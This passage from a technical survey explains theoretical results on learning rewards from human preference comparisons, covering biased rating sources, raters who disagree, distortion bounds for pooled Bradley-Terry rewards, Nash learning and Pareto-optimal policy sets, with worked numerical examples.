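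No algorithm can avoid the dependence on ω. Suppose one of two actions has a true win probability of 0.52 and the other 0.5, but every source answers by tossing a fair coin. Over 10,000 episodes, each source deviates from the true probabilities by at most 200 in total. The learner cannot tell which action is better, so it picks the wrong one half the time on average, for a regret of 100. If the sources' average deviation does not shrink as the number of episodes $K$ grows, ω grows like $K$, and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

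Ignoring the bias can lead to much higher regret. An optimistic learner that attributes all errors to random noise may rule out the true reward and then keep choosing policies that look good only because of the bias. Its regret can reach $\omega\sqrt{K}$. With $\omega = 10$ and 10,000 episodes, that is 1,000, compared with 60 for the better rate with 4 sources, ignoring constants and $d$. The paper takes the key step in this argument from earlier work on bandits with corrupted rewards. The paper's own algorithm gives less weight to the comparisons that earlier data left most uncertain, because bias there would distort the estimate most.

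When the transitions are unknown, the regret bound gains a term that grows like $\sqrt{K}$ and does not depend on $M$, because adding sources gives the learner more opinions about the same trajectories without giving it more experience of the environment. The learner also needs an upper limit on ω in advance. If that limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the learner cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether the limit is too low.

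### Raters who want different things

Sometimes no single reward is the true one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Information about a grant for low-income students is very valuable to a few users and slightly annoying to the rest.

To put numbers on this, suppose that 15% of users give the grant information a reward of 1 and other content 0, while 85% give the grant information 0 and other content 0.1. The average reward is 0.15 for the grant information and 0.085 for other content. If each user follows the Bradley-Terry model with $\eta = 5$, the grant information wins

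$$0.15\,\sigma(5) + 0.85\,\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.47$$

of the pooled comparisons. A policy that always gives other content therefore wins most comparisons, although a policy that always gives the grant information has the higher average reward. The cause is the same as for the risky policy that rarely earned a large reward: a very large advantage adds little more to the win probability than a fairly large one. With a linear link function, the pooled comparisons would rank the two policies correctly.

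More data of the same kind would not show which option has the higher average reward. If every user preferred other content by 0.024, the grant information would also win 47% of the time, but other content would then have the higher average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that even with two options and two types of user, no method can learn to rank the options by average reward without information about who gave each answer.

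Repeating questions can distinguish these two populations. If each user answered twice independently, both answers would favour the grant information 27% of the time in the divided population and 22% in the uniform one. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repetitions per user and task are necessary, and notes that such repetitions may be hard to obtain. People may also remember their first answer, in which case the two answers would not be independent.

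Pooling raters' comparisons does no harm if disagreement affects all options alike. A reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this ranking matches the ranking by average reward if the raters' deviations from each option's average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. The grant example does not meet this condition, because the deviations are far larger for the grant information.

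They also tested pooling on comparisons of chatbot answers, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They then used the fitted rewards to score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into producing harmful content. The reward fitted to the pooled data scored the harmful response higher for 25% of the prompts, compared with 52% for the helpfulness data alone and 4% for the harmlessness data alone. When they instead fitted a distribution of rewards to each response and ranked responses by the low end of that distribution, the best version reduced the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The experiment shows that mixing two criteria changes which responses the fitted reward ranks higher, but it does not measure average welfare.

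### How far pooled comparisons can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound how much average reward can be lost when raters disagree. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average reward to the average reward of the chosen policy. They assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that every rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same scale.

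Their main proof is short. Write $U(\pi)$ for a policy's average reward over raters. The logistic curve lies close enough to a straight line that, for any two policies,

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,U(\pi) - \big(\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12\big)\,U(\pi').$$

Let $\pi$ be a von Neumann winner and $\pi'$ the policy with the highest average reward. The left-hand side is then at least zero, so

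$$\frac{U(\pi')}{U(\pi)} \le \frac{\eta}{4\sigma(\eta) - 2}.$$

| Scale η | Distortion of the von Neumann winner | Upper bound for a fitted Bradley-Terry reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 |

The same inequality applies when averaging over random outcomes instead of raters. With $\eta = 5$ and trajectory rewards between 0 and 1, the value of a von Neumann winner is at least 39% of the highest value.

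No method can improve on the middle column if each rater gives one answer and there are many options. Suppose $\eta = 5$, and 19.9% of raters give one special option a reward of 1 and every other option 0, while the remaining raters give the special option 0 and every other option 0.1. Every comparison, pooled across raters, is then a fair coin toss, so the data cannot reveal which option is special, even though its average reward is about 2.5 times that of any other.

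Raters' mistakes are again useful because they indicate how strong a preference is. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), no deterministic rule has bounded distortion when voters supply exact rankings and nothing else is known about their rewards. Under the same conditions, the best randomised rule for many voters picks an option uniformly at random. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) derives distortion bounds for noisy voters whose rankings of all the options follow the Plackett-Luce model.

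A fitted reward can do far worse than the table suggests when the policy must stay close to a reference policy. Suppose $\eta = 10$ and there are three responses. One rater in 5,000 assigns reward 1 to $b$ and 0 to $a$ and $c$. Everyone else assigns 0.1 to $a$, 0 to $b$ and 1 to $c$. Both $a$ and $b$ almost always lose to $c$, but $b$ beats it slightly more often (0.025% of the time against 0.022%) because of the few raters who prefer $b$. If nearly all comparisons involve $c$, the fitted reward therefore ranks $b$ above $a$. This does no harm while the policy can choose $c$. But if the reference policy rarely produces $c$, a learner that must stay close to it chooses $b$ almost every time, even though the average reward of $b$ is 1/500 that of $a$.

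Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion can grow exponentially with η in this way, whereas Nash learning satisfies the bound in the middle column for any reference policy. In Nash learning, both players must stay close to the reference policy, so the outcome of the game depends on the direct comparison between $a$ and $b$, which $a$ wins 73% of the time. But the learner has to estimate that win rate from a dataset like this one, which contains very few comparisons of $a$ with $b$.

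These results also require rewards to be comparable across raters. Comparisons reveal only the product of a rater's scale and reward, so they cannot distinguish a rater who tells options apart twice as reliably from one who cares twice as much. Assuming a common scale removes this ambiguity, but the comparisons cannot justify the assumption. Without it, even unlimited answers from every rater would not determine the average reward.

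### Pareto optimality as a weaker target

Pareto optimality avoids comparing one rater's reward with another's. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is at least as good for every rater and better for at least one. In the grant example, both policies are Pareto optimal if the assistant has to treat all users alike. If it can tell who has a low income, it can give each group what that group prefers. Compared with either policy, this is better for one group and no worse for the other, so neither policy is Pareto optimal any more.

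Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, but common methods can still fail to meet it. With a single rater, it means having the highest value, which the von Neumann winner may not have when outcomes are random. Restrictions on the reward function can also cause failures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an example by Ge and colleagues with six options and two groups of voters, in which every voter ranks one particular option above another. A Bradley-Terry reward that is linear in the options' features can fail to respect this unanimous preference, because the same few weights have to score all six options.

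In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) look for a set of policies that includes the best one for each group of raters, without knowing who belongs to which group. They treat each preference as a separate objective. A policy satisfies a preference if it makes the preferred segment more likely than the other one. Their theorem states that, without noise, each group's optimal policy is Pareto optimal. The paper's definition of Pareto optimality is too strict, because it requires the policy to satisfy a preference that no other policy satisfies, and a slightly altered policy would satisfy it too. Under the usual definition, the theorem holds if the policy satisfies all the group's preferences and the group has judged every pair in the dataset. Satisfying any other preference would then mean violating one of the group's own.

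Their algorithm finds such policies by lexicase selection. It puts the preferences in random order and discards the candidates that fail the first one, then those that fail the second, and so on. It skips any preference that all the remaining candidates fail. Different orders favour different groups, so repeating the process keeps a varied set of policies, which the algorithm then alters at random and filters again.

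Someone still has to decide which policy each user gets. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes a single policy that represents groups in proportion to their size. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) instead seeks welfare guarantees for each group. It notes that learning separately for every combination of overlapping groups splits the data and can require up to $2^G$ learning problems for $G$ groups, or 1,024 for ten groups.
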